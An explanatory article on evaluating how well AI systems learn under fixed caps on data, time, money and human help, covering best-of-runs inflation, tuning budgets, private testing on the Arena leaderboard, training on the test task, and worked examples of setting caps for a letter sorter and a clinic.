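# Restricted-Resource Evaluation: Measuring How Well an AI System Learns Under Limits on Data, Time and Money

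## What a restricted-resource evaluation measures

A restricted-resource evaluation tests how well an AI system learns a new task when the tester has fixed in advance how much data, time, money and human help the learning may use. The system learns within those limits, sometimes with its developers' help, and the tester then scores it on cases that neither the system nor its developers have seen. In the more familiar practice, developers adjust a system to a known task with no set limit on time or money and report the best score they reach.

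Suppose a company wants software that sorts its incoming letters by department. System A sorts 90% of the test letters correctly after training on a million sorted letters and three weeks of expert tuning. System B sorts 80% correctly after 50 letters and one hour. Which system learns better, and which should a company with 50 sorted letters choose?

These figures don't show which system learns better. A had twenty thousand times as many letters as B. It may learn slowly and have needed them, or it may have reached 85% after its first 50 and spent three weeks gaining the last five points. B may have learned the task in an hour, or its builders may have trained it on another company's letters the year before, so that it already sorted 78% correctly when timing began.

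The company's decision is easier. B's 80% is the only relevant result it has, so B is the sensible choice until someone tests A with 50 letters and an hour. The company need not care much when B learned the task, as long as the company's letters resemble the ones in the test.

### The basic terms

Training is the stage when a system changes in response to examples or feedback, and testing is when someone scores it on new cases. A benchmark is a standard test with fixed inputs and known right answers that anyone can use to score any system. Prior knowledge is whatever a system brings to the test from its design and earlier training, such as anything B learned if it spent a year with another company's post.

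A withheld test uses material that neither the system nor its developers can access before scoring. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) distinguishes four datasets in its manual on testing AI-enabled systems. Developers train on one, adjust settings on another, and share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the same thing. The developers never see the fourth, the independent test dataset, which has no instance in common with the other three.

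A cap is the upper limit on one resource, such as 50 letters, one hour or $500. A cap on data does not limit time or money. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), AI agents rewrite game-playing programs to make them more competitive. The rules limit how many practice opponents and full evaluations an agent may use, but set no separate limit on edits, time or tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). An agent could therefore, in principle, think for a week between two matches and stay within its budget.

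A's 90% is the kind of score that comes from a developer-tuned benchmark, where developers adjust their systems to the benchmark with no limit on effort. The tuning may account for little or much of such a score.

A red team is a group of people or automated systems that tries to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, gives red teams the job of finding possible attacks, which testers can then try on the system. Red teams use resources too, so two people attacking for a weekend have not run the same test as twenty people attacking for six months, even if both teams report finding nothing.

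### How developers can buy skill

The standard argument for controlling resources comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. His first example is chess. In the 1970s many people thought that a machine would need planning, learning and most of human reasoning to play chess well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with none of these general abilities; its builders had learned how to make a chess machine. When a person plays chess well, we can infer a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player had to acquire the skill. We can't make the same inference about a machine that reached that level in a different way.

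Chollet describes two ways this can happen. In one, engineers write their own knowledge into the system. If a programmer writes a chatbot's reply to every expected question, the replies show the programmer's intelligence rather than the program's.

A program can also reach a high score by using a lot of data. Suppose a program stores every situation it has met together with a good response, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. It generalises very little, and only as far as its rule for measuring nearness allows. Yet it can play any video game well if it stores enough situations, because a game can generate them without end. Going from a thousand stored situations to a billion raises the program's score but doesn't make it any better at handling situations unlike those it has stored.

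Chollet's contemporary example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. After practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years, it could beat top players in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of the public gaining access to it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet thought that the deep-learning systems of 2019 worked much like the lookup program, though he allowed that later methods might generalise better. Today's systems do far more than those did, but his argument about measurement does not depend on his view of the 2019 systems. With unlimited data or preparation, a system can score highly whether it generalises well or hardly at all, so the score alone cannot show how well it generalises.

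He therefore defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much practice it had), and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks (roughly how far they lie from anything the priors and practice already cover). By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks they were not told about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

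Every condition in that comparison matters, as the letter sorters show. Suppose a tester gives A and B 50 letters and an hour each. A goes from 20% to 60%, and B goes from 78% to 80%. B finishes higher, but A gains far more. We can't rank them by Chollet's definition, because they did not start with similar knowledge and points near the top may be harder to gain than points near the bottom. Caps equalise experience, but equalising prior knowledge takes other methods, such as choosing tasks that are new to everyone.

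Most objections to Chollet's definition concern the word "intelligence". The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling" notion reduces to it. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares learning efficiency with five other definitions and prefers one based on prediction. These objections do little to undermine Chollet's position, since he offers his definition as useful, not as the only true one. They matter even less to a tester, because "B learned this task better than A under these limits" is a claim about learning and doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence.

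*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, like the one Chollet built to go with his definition, may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle and little else. The same concern applies to letters, since a capped test on one kind of task is evidence about learning that kind of task.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter object to including resource limits in a definition of intelligence at all, calling them "either superfluous, or wrong". They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not rank it above the person for having a smaller brain. Pei Wang, whose definition requires a system to cope with insufficient knowledge and resources, replies in *Intelligence under restriction* that systems with limited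 resources have fundamentally different properties from those with unlimited resources, and that a limited system need not approach an unlimited one as its resources grow.

The rat example seems a fair point about the word, but Wang's reply matters for testing because it means that nobody can take a score from an unlimited run and scale it down. Wang mentions algorithms that need three seconds to solve a problem. A user who stops one after two seconds gets no answer, rather than two thirds of one. Likewise, we can't infer A's score after 50 letters from its 90% after a million.

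### The costs that a score leaves out

Chollet grants that skill alone is the right measure if the only aim is to do the task exactly as specified. A company that has a million sorted letters, and whose post never changes, can buy A on the strength of its 90% score. But that score leaves out the work of sorting the letters and the money paid to the experts.

*Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* (Martínez-Plumed et al., 2022) calls such resources the neglected dimensions of AI progress. Researchers plot accuracy or game ratings year by year but leave out the data, expert knowledge, human oversight, computation and time used to achieve them. The paper lists ten resources, shown here with examples from the letter-sorting case.

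| Resource | What it covers | Letter-sorting example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examples, measurements, queries | A's million sorted letters |
| Knowledge | Rules, constraints and preferences that people supply | A list of the products each department handles |
| Software | Algorithms, libraries, operating system | A program that reads handwriting |
| Hardware | Computers, sensors, moving parts | The scanner |
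| Manipulation | Hands-on help and oversight by people | A clerk who corrects misdirected letters |
| Computation | Use of processors | Training on rented chips |
| Network | Communication | A link to a model that runs elsewhere |
| Time | Calendar time, waiting included | A full year, if post in January differs from post in July |
| Load | Size of the finished system | Storage on the company's server |
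| Energy | Power to build or run the system | The electricity bill |

The boundaries between resources are fuzzy, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge. Labelled data is a product of human work, so a team whose data is capped may be able to make up the difference by buying expert hours. Calendar time is harder to replace, since adding people does not shorten the wait for a particular date.

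The cost per customer also depends on whether the preparation is done once for everyone or repeated for each customer. Say A's developers spent $1 million on letters and tuning, and fitting A to each customer costs another $200. The average cost is $100,200 per customer with ten customers and $300 with ten thousand, and it approaches $200 as more are added. Charging all of this shared preparation to a single customer would greatly overstate A's cost, but if every customer needs another three weeks of experts' time, leaving that out would greatly understate it.

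Some recent benchmarks specify part of this accounting in advance. *AgentSLABench* (2026) limits the processor use, memory, running time and network traffic for each task, and distinguishes "success at any cost" from success within those limits. The limits apply to what an agent uses while it works, so they would not cover the million letters A used before the test began.

An evaluation can also fix the score and measure the resources needed to reach it. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, think the most important measures of learning probably relate a chosen level of performance to the time, knowledge and other resources needed to reach it. One example is the training time needed to reach 0.9 on some scale. They too warn that existing knowledge speeds up learning, as knowing the letters of the alphabet helps a child learn to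 read. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) treats the resource needed for a fixed level of performance as a measure separate from the list of inputs and from the score.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues disagree with Chollet about why a system's resources should be capped. Researchers sometimes say that a system with too much data or built-in knowledge has cheated. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues think this depends mostly on what the resource costs, so they would have little objection if sorted letters were free. Chollet's argument implies that if A trained on a million free letters, we still wouldn't know how well it generalises. Both are reasonable grounds for setting a cap.

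### Interpretability and operational representativeness

One reason to cap resources is that the right caps make scores easier to interpret, because a tester can attribute them to learning. If A and B each get 50 letters, an hour and no help, any difference between their scores must come from how they learn, what they already knew, or luck.

*When AI Designs AI* (2026) tested six AI agents on six machine-learning tasks, allowing each attempt up to 24 hours on a single graphics processor and at most ten successive solutions. After each solution, the agent received only a single score, never the right answers to individual test cases. Each agent tried each task both with and without a set of reference papers and their code, for a total of 72 configurations. Because the limits were the same either way, a consistent gap in scores suggests that the reference material made the difference.

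A test with capped resources measures learning only if it gives the system something to learn from, such as feedback on earlier attempts, and the tester checks that later attempts improve because of it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) observes that many benchmarks give a system old conversations or a knowledge base and then test it with questions about them. A good score on such a benchmark shows that the system can find and use the information it was given, but usually cannot show that it formed a new ability during the test.

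The other reason is operational representativeness, which means that with the right caps, the score predicts how the system will do in actual use. The term comes from military testing, where equipment that works on the manufacturer's range may still fail with an ordinary crew in bad weather. *Title 10—Armed Forces*, part of US law, defines operational test and evaluation as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" and the evaluation of its results. Its purpose is to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users". The law also separates this work from development, so the official in charge may advise on developmental testing but cannot be responsible for it.

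In Instruction 5000.98, DoD (2024) defines a system, threat, target or environment as operationally representative if it is one that the system under test "may use or encounter in real-world operations". The instruction also requires trained operators and a version of the system that represents what the forces will receive. For cybersecurity tests, a summary by DoD (2023) adds maintainers, training and support documentation, as well as the help desk, which a laboratory test would probably leave out.

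None of these documents specifies what resources a system may use to learn, and the DoD manual on AI does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The term therefore has to be extended to cover a test with capped resources. In such a test, the system should have about the same letters, hours, money and helpers as a real user would have.

### When the two reasons conflict

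One set of caps often serves both purposes tolerably well, but sometimes it cannot. In the earlier example, the tester gave A and B 50 letters and an hour each, on identical machines with no human help, and found B ahead by 80% to 60%. The comparison is clean, but no company works under those conditions. A real customer has 50 sorted letters, a clerk who can answer questions, and a week before the software has to run.

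Suppose A reaches 88% and B 83% under those conditions. The company should now choose A, but the tester can no longer say that A learns better from the same material, because A may have asked the clerk more questions or had a more patient clerk. Allowing each system exactly 40 questions would make the comparison somewhat fairer but also somewhat less realistic, since real clerks don't set a quota.

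*HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with the files on a personal computer, compares simple search systems, agents that type commands, and a commercial product, ChatGPT's agent mode. Each system gets a budget that suits its method, specified beforehand, rather than one matched budget for all. The commercial product runs under the practical limits of the hosted service. The scores are probably closer to what a user of each system would see, but they are weaker evidence about which underlying method is better, because a difference in scores may come from a difference in budgets.

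*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between internal validity, which is whether a score reflects the capability it is meant to measure, and external validity, which is whether that capability carries over to real use. A single cap can threaten either one, depending on the claim. In the paper's example, a token limit stops an agent halfway through a cyberattack. If the tester wants to know what the agent can do in general, the score lacks internal validity. If the claim is only about this model with this budget and this harness (the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory), the score is internally valid, but its external validity is in doubt because a real attacker might not stop at the same point.

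The tester therefore has to decide what claim the evaluation should support before setting the caps. For research on learning methods, it makes sense to accept an unrealistic one-hour limit to get a fair comparison. For a decision about what to buy or deploy, the caps should probably match the user's real conditions, even if that makes the comparison less fair. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, has an entry for trade-offs between internal and external validity and how they might affect interpretation. For the letter sorters, it would be enough to write that the tester allowed one hour and no clerk in order to compare A with B, and that any real customer would allow more time and some help from a clerk.

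## How developer tuning raises a benchmark score

System A's developers tuned it for three weeks before they reported a score of 90%. Some of that work probably made A better at sorting letters, and some may only have raised the score. The crudest way to raise the score is to run the test several times and report the best result.

### Reporting the best of several runs

Many AI systems score differently each time someone trains or tests them, because training starts from random numbers and many models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a letter sorter scores 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of its runs land between 58 and 62. A team that runs it once should expect to report 60. If the team runs the same sorter ten times and reports the best run, it should expect about 63.1, and with a hundred runs about 65.0.

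These figures assume that the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, writes the expected inflation as

$$\mathrm{E}[\max(Z_1,\ldots,Z_K)]\cdot\sigma$$

where K is the number of runs, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and each Z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first factor is about 1.54 for ten runs, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, so the first few extra runs raise the score the most. The second factor means that a noisy test is easier to exploit. If the sorter's scores varied by only 0.5, a hundred runs would lift the reported score to about 61.3.

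Researchers do use this many runs. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) describe a follow-up to Google's language model BERT in which researchers took the best of 20 or 100 random starts to reach test scores comparable to the original's. They praise the follow-up for reporting the spread of results as well as the best one.

Whether the extra points are real depends on why the runs differ. If all ten runs used the same sorter and only luck separated them, the winner will average 60 on new letters, like the rest. If the team built ten versions that really differ in ability, and the test measured each one exactly, the winner will average 63.1 on new letters too. Most cases lie in between. Suppose half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) comes from real differences and half from luck. The best of ten versions will still score about 63.1 on the test,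 but it should score about 61.5 on new letters, so about half of the gain is real.

The usual safeguard is to choose between versions using one set of data, the validation set, and to report the chosen version's score on another, the test set. Any luck that helped that version on the validation set doesn't carry over to the test set, so its test score is a fair estimate of what it can do. The safeguard fails once a team looks at its test scores, adjusts the system and tries again, because it is then using the test set as a second validation set.

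Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, limits this problem by showing entrants a public score while they work and ranking them at the end by a private score on withheld cases. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) contains one entrant's record from such a competition. The entrant's best private score, 0.860, came from a model with a public score of 0.844, while the entrant's best public scores were between 0.852 and 0.856. Choosing by public score, as competitors normally do, would have discarded the best model. The entrant also documents the trick of downloading someone else's shared model, adding random noise to its weights and submitting the result as a new entry.

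Developers who can run a benchmark themselves can raise their score without building a new model. Messing points out that they can try different prompts and scoring settings until one gives a favourable result, and cites earlier work in which changing only the prompt's formatting moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 points.

### Rankings that reverse with the tuning budget

Developers can also change a run's hyperparameters, which are settings they choose before training starts, such as how large a correction the system makes after each mistake. Finding a good combination takes many trials. The best score rises with the number of trials for the same reason it rises with repeated runs, but more of the gain is likely to be real improvement.

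Dodge and colleagues want researchers to publish this whole relationship instead of its last point. Their formula takes the validation scores from trials a team has already run and estimates the best score it should expect from n trials:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right)$$

Here P̂(V ≤ v) is the share of completed trials that scored v or less. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that n randomly chosen trials all score v or less. Subtracting the chance that they all score below v leaves the chance that the best of them scores exactly v. The sum then averages the possible best scores, weighting each by its chance.

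Say a team has run four trials, which scored 57, 59, 61 and 63. For n = 1 the formula gives their mean, 60. For n = 2 the chances that the best score is 57, 59, 61 or 63 are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected best is 61.25. For n = 4 it is about 62.2.

That last figure looks odd, since the best of the four trials scored 63. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, show that the estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and they derive an unbiased alternative. The error here arises because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. Averaging over the six pairs of different trials gives 61.7 for n = 2, not 61.25. A team with few trials should use the corrected version, but even then, which of two methods scores better can depend on how much tuning each has had.

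Dodge and colleagues found in several comparisons that the best method depended on the tuning budget. In one, they gave 50 trials each to two programs that sort film reviews into five grades of approval. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, and a convolutional neural network did with more. In a second comparison, on a two-grade version of the task, they tested three ways of representing words as numbers. GloVe, the oldest and least computationally demanding, was best for budgets under two hours. Leaving a newer one, ELMo, unchanged was best between about six hours and a day, but by ten days ELMo did better with further training on the task. An earlier paper had concluded that leaving ELMo unchanged was preferable, which was correct for a budget of about a day.

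Readers usually can't check the tuning budget behind a published score. Dodge and colleagues looked at 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported how many trials it took to find them. They tried to estimate some budgets themselves. For one well-known question-answering model, the expected score matched the published one only after 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor. In a paper comparing a new model with older ones, matching the published scores took 20 trials for the new model and only two for the simplest baseline. With more tuning, every model in that paper beat its published score by a substantial margin.

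A comparison between systems with unequal tuning budgets can still be informative if the system with less tuning wins, because more tuning would only help it. If the system with more tuning wins, the difference may come from the system, the tuning, or both, as in the original comparison of the letter sorters.

### Private trials on a public leaderboard

Developers can also use the benchmark itself to choose the best of several versions, if its operator lets them test them in private. The best-documented case is from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses, much as chess ratings do.

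*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several authors disclose that they worked at Cohere, which had models on the same leaderboard. The team sampled live contests from January to March 2025 and traced 27 private models to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. They found none from academic laboratories. The leaderboard's operator did not require providers to publish the scores of all their private models.

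To estimate how much this raises a score, Singh and colleagues simulated a provider whose models average 1,200 points. Testing 20 variants and keeping the best one raised the expected score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which is inconsistent with that result. In a small experiment on the real site, the researchers also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the operator. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

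LMArena, the operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could submit private variants, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that the scores of the identical copies lay within each other's margins of error. It also objected that the spread in the paper's simulation was arbitrary, and that this choice, rather than the site's data, produced the 50 or 100 points. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that *The Leaderboard Illusion* confuses lucky noise, which fades, with the selection of a variant that really is better, which LMArena considers part of a benchmark's job.

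Later evidence mostly supports the operator on how much of the gain is luck. Messing resampled 4,676 real contests and found that picking the best of 27 variants would add about 45 points when a typical model had only 163 votes. At 3,464 votes, the median when a model joins the live leaderboard, the projected gain falls to about 10 points. More votes don't help as much when an automated judge replaces the voters, because the judge's biases stay the same however many contests it decides. With a single judge and a single prompt, Messing projects a gain of 41 points at 3,464 contests. Averaging over three judges and five prompts cuts that to 7.

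Ten points may still matter. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model on Arena would beat the twentieth-place model only 58% of the time. On the usual rating scale, that puts the two about 56 points apart, or roughly three points per place. A model that gained 11 points by luck would then rise three or four places until new votes gradually removed the gain.

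Hays and colleagues also prove that under this kind of ranking a provider can gain by entering copies of a model that has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first. Each copy gives the provider another chance at first place. Adding copies also changes the competition for every other model, but they show that this effect is small. They propose that each provider rank its own models before the votes come in. Where the votes contradict that ranking, every model involved gets the lowest of the disputed scores, so the provider gains nothing from a copy that scores well by luck.

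If Meta tries 27 variants and one is truly better, the gain is real and users get a better model, as the operator says. But a rival that tried only one variant had a smaller tuning budget, and Singh and colleagues show in simulation that this difference alone can make a weaker family of models outrank a stronger one. The published score may be accurate for the winning variant but misleading about which company builds better models.

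The score is also accurate only if the public receives the variant that users voted on. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator then added the public version as a separate entry.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private result and to limit how many variants each provider can test at once, for example to three. Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), does neither. Providers may still test several variants and receive the results in private. If they later release a model tested this way, its score remains "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, which addresses lucky scores but not unequal tuning.

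### Training on the test task

A developer can also raise a score before any testing begins, by preparing the system for the kind of question in the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They distinguish it from contamination, the presence of test material or close copies of it in the training data, and don't regard it as malpractice. If a benchmark consists of multiple-choice science questions, a developer might train a model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions, which gives it practice at that type of test without showing it the test itself.

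Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, newer models had seemed more accurate than older ones for the same amount of computation, but after adjusting for task-specific training, they found that old and new models followed the same curve. Some abilities had also seemed to emerge abruptly once models reached a certain size. They report that these jumps largely vanish after the adjustment, with accuracy starting to rise in much smaller models.

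Developers can choose training data to suit a benchmark without copying any of it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to do this with web pages. The researchers take a sample of ten million documents, less than 0.1% of the pool, and score each by its similarity to examples from the target benchmarks. They then train a program to predict those scores and use it to filter the entire pool. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, so a search for copied test questions would probably find few in such a training set.

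Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena conversations can double a model's score on Arena requests without improving its score on another test. They trained three copies of a model for the same number of steps, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the data, and compared each copy's answers with a Llama model's on 500 difficult requests taken from Arena. An automated judge preferred the copies' answers 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data brought no improvement there. LMArena fairly objects that 500 fixed requests and an automated judge are not the live site, and the experiment doesn't show how many points a provider would gain with real voters.

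The remedy has its own weakness, because someone has to decide what the common training should contain. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Some benchmarks have no suitable training set. MMLU, for example, tests knowledge, but its validation set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions.

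Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one labelled example. They first train the model on that example by reinforcement learning to teach it the task's format. The model then answers each benchmark question many times, and the training rewards the most common answer to each question, without using the correct answers. Using a different initial example changed the result by less than one point. Because this method trains on the test's own questions, they also trained models on half the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

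They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, and to several versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. In the published scores, these versions beat the original by 27 points on average. After every model had received the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared. One exception was a version trained on answers from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, which kept a consistent lead. Much of the reported improvement in reasoning therefore seems to have been familiarity with the task, which the original model could gain quickly with the same preparation.

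Like B's possible head start on the letters, this need not concern a buyer who will use the model on similar work without further training. It matters more to a buyer who will train it first, and to anyone using the score as evidence that a new training method teaches better reasoning.

### Weng's critique of post-selection

The computer scientist Juyang Weng makes a much broader complaint in *Post-Selections in AI and How to Avoid Them* (2021). He argues that AI researchers commonly train many networks from different random starting points and report only the luckiest. He calls this post-selection. Either a program or a person can do the selecting, using validation data or, worse, test data. Weng also counts it as post-selection when engineers design features by hand after seeing the test set.

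Weng says that a fair comparison should take account of three learning conditions:

1. The restrictions on how the system learns. These include whether its designers built it for one task, whether it learns from a fixed batch of data or bit by bit, and what it can sense and do.
2. Its training experience.
3. A limited amount of computational resources, including the number of artificial neurons inside the network.

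The second and third closely match caps on data and computation, and the first covers some of what a tester would call prior knowledge. Weng notes that the ImageNet competitions, which did much to popularise deep learning, controlled none of the three. Weng also wants researchers to report the errors of every network they trained, throughout its training. In the earlier example, a team that ran its sorter ten times would then have to publish all ten results, and readers would see the average of about 60 as well as the best score of 63.

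Other researchers accept parts of Weng's criticism. Dodge and colleagues had already asked researchers to report the number of trials and the distribution of scores, and Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every private result. But Dodge and colleagues treat choosing a model on validation data as ordinary practice that should be disclosed, while Weng considers it a flaw in the protocol. The practice seems defensible when the final score comes from a separate test, though it still hides the resources used to train the discarded networks.

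Weng also makes claims that go well beyond reporting. He argues that fixed datasets are the wrong basis for learning, because in real life what a learner sees next depends on what it does. He calls this claim controversial himself, and applies it even to photographs, because people move their eyes when they look at one. He also recommends his own kind of network for avoiding post-selection. A tester can adopt the three conditions without accepting either claim.

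### Equal and stated tuning budgets

The direct way to fix unequal tuning is to give every entrant the same tuning budget and publish it. AlgoPerf, a competition run by the engineering consortium MLCommons, does this for the algorithms that train neural networks. It measures how long each algorithm takes to train various networks to a target score, and entrants can compete under either of two tuning rules.

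Under the external-tuning rule, an entrant specifies in advance which hyperparameter settings to search, and must use the same search for every task. The organisers try a small, fixed number of those settings and count the fastest successful run. Under the self-tuning rule, the algorithm has to find good settings by itself, and the time it spends doing so counts towards its result. External tuning suits a user who can run a few attempts in parallel, while self-tuning suits a user who can run only one.

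In the first round, with results published in August 2024, an entry using the Distributed Shampoo algorithm won under external tuning, and one using Schedule-Free AdamW won under self-tuning. Because the two contests had separate entries, we can't conclude from these wins which algorithm is better overall. Users can still learn what to expect from each algorithm under a known amount of tuning, which they couldn't learn from a single leaderboard with unrestricted tuning.

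Dodge and colleagues admit that equal budgets are not perfectly fair. Ten trials may explore one method's settings thoroughly but barely begin to explore another's. Counting hours instead of trials changes who benefits. In their film-review comparison, a trial took about 39 seconds for the neural network on a graphics processor and 1.6 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor, so a cap in seconds would have allowed the simpler method about 25 times as many trials. People also know good settings for popular methods from years of earlier use, and that experience is hard to count against the budget. AlgoPerf's requirement to specify the search in advance makes some of that knowledge visible, but an entrant can still spend months working out which search to submit.

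### Whether tuning is part of the product

A sensible objection to all these controls is that customers buy the tuned system. If three weeks of expert work took A from 85% to 90%, it will sort more real letters correctly. LMArena took this view of its own leaderboard. In a statement quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, it said it was "a positive thing" if testing before release helps developers fit their models to the preferences of millions of people.

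The objection holds for the points that are real gains, provided that the customer gets the same version and uses it for the same work. But the 90% then reflects both A and the team that tuned it. Another team might have reached 86% with the same system, and A's own team might have reached 93% with B. Treating the score as a property of A alone assumes that the team made no difference.

The distinction matters to buyers when their task differs from the benchmark. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Academic researchers generally found public benchmarks suitable for tracking progress, but people working on products and policy often found them inadequate for real decisions. A low score could rule a model out, but a high one didn't guarantee its deployment. Some organisations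 built their own tests to match their actual use.

So a company considering A should ask whether the purchase includes tuning by the supplier. If the contract includes three weeks of the supplier's work, the test should allow the same. If the company will get only the software and a manual, it needs to know how A scores after its own staff have spent a few days tuning it.

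## Setting the caps on data, time and money

A few days of tuning by a company's own staff is still too vague a condition to test, because it doesn't specify how many days, which staff, or whether they may spend money. The company will learn more from a test whose limits match its own circumstances than from one that uses round numbers. The tester can set up such a test in four steps: write down the claim that the result must support, describe the situation of use, derive each cap from that description, and add an uncapped run for contrast.

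### Caps for a clinic

Suppose a clinic codes every patient record by diagnosis, and its health authority is replacing the coding scheme. The manager is considering software that learns from examples to assign the new codes. The tester first writes a claim that could turn out to be false: with the clinic's resources, the software will code at least 85% of new records correctly by the day the scheme starts. A researcher comparing how fast two programs learn would write a different claim and set different caps.

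The next step is to describe the situation of use in enough detail to derive each numerical cap from a fact about it. The authority publishes the final list of codes on a Monday, and the scheme starts the following Monday. The clinic has one coder, who can spend 20 hours before Wednesday evening recoding old records under the new scheme, at about ten records an hour. Staff will install the software over the weekend, so it has to be ready by Friday evening. The manager can spend $500 without asking the clinic's partners, who don't meet again until next month.

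| Resource | The clinic's circumstances | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 20 hours of coding at ten records an hour | 200 labelled records |
| Time | Wednesday evening to Friday evening | Two days |
| Money | The most the manager can approve alone | $500 |
| Human help | The coder is free for an hour on Thursday and an hour on Friday | Two hours |

The tester also has to say what counts against each cap. Here the $500 covers rented processors, charges for commercial models and any outside labour. It doesn't cover the coder's wages, because the cap on records already accounts for that time. The coder may use the two hours to explain a code but not to label more records, because that could raise the total to 220. The two days are calendar days and include nights, downloads and failed runs, because the scheme's Monday start is fixed.

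The records in the withheld test don't count against the 200, since the clinic wouldn't need them in actual use. The tester needs a fair number of them. With 400, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the software would have to score about 89% to support the claim convincingly.

For the uncapped run, the supplier prepares the same software for the same test using any resources it can obtain. Suppose it uses 5,000 records from other clinics, three weeks and $20,000, and the software scores 91%, compared with 78% under the caps. The claim is false, but the manager now knows that the software can do the job and that the clinic's limits lowered its score. If the software had scored 78% in both runs, more resources would probably have been a waste of money.

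The uncapped run doesn't show which limit was responsible, so the tester may want to loosen the caps one at a time. Suppose the score reaches 89% with 400 records, 79% with ten days and 78% with $2,000. The clinic should then look for another 20 hours of coding rather than spend more money. A small gain from loosening one cap doesn't prove that the cap has no effect, because extra records might help only if the software also has a third day to learn from them. A score curve, which plots the score against the resources spent, shows more but needs more runs.

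### A language announced at the start

In 2018, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an evaluation that included nearly all of these steps. It was the third of four annual rounds called LoReHLT (Low Resource Human Language Technologies). NIST designed the rounds with the US military's research agency, DARPA, for DARPA's LORELEI programme (Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents).

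DARPA intended the technology for disasters in regions whose languages few computer systems can handle. After an earthquake, for example, people post messages about collapsed buildings and a lack of water, and relief workers who can't read them need to know where to go. DARPA wanted the technology to start helping within 24 hours of a new language being needed. According to another description of the programme, DARPA planned for first results after 24 hours and more detailed ones after a week and a month.

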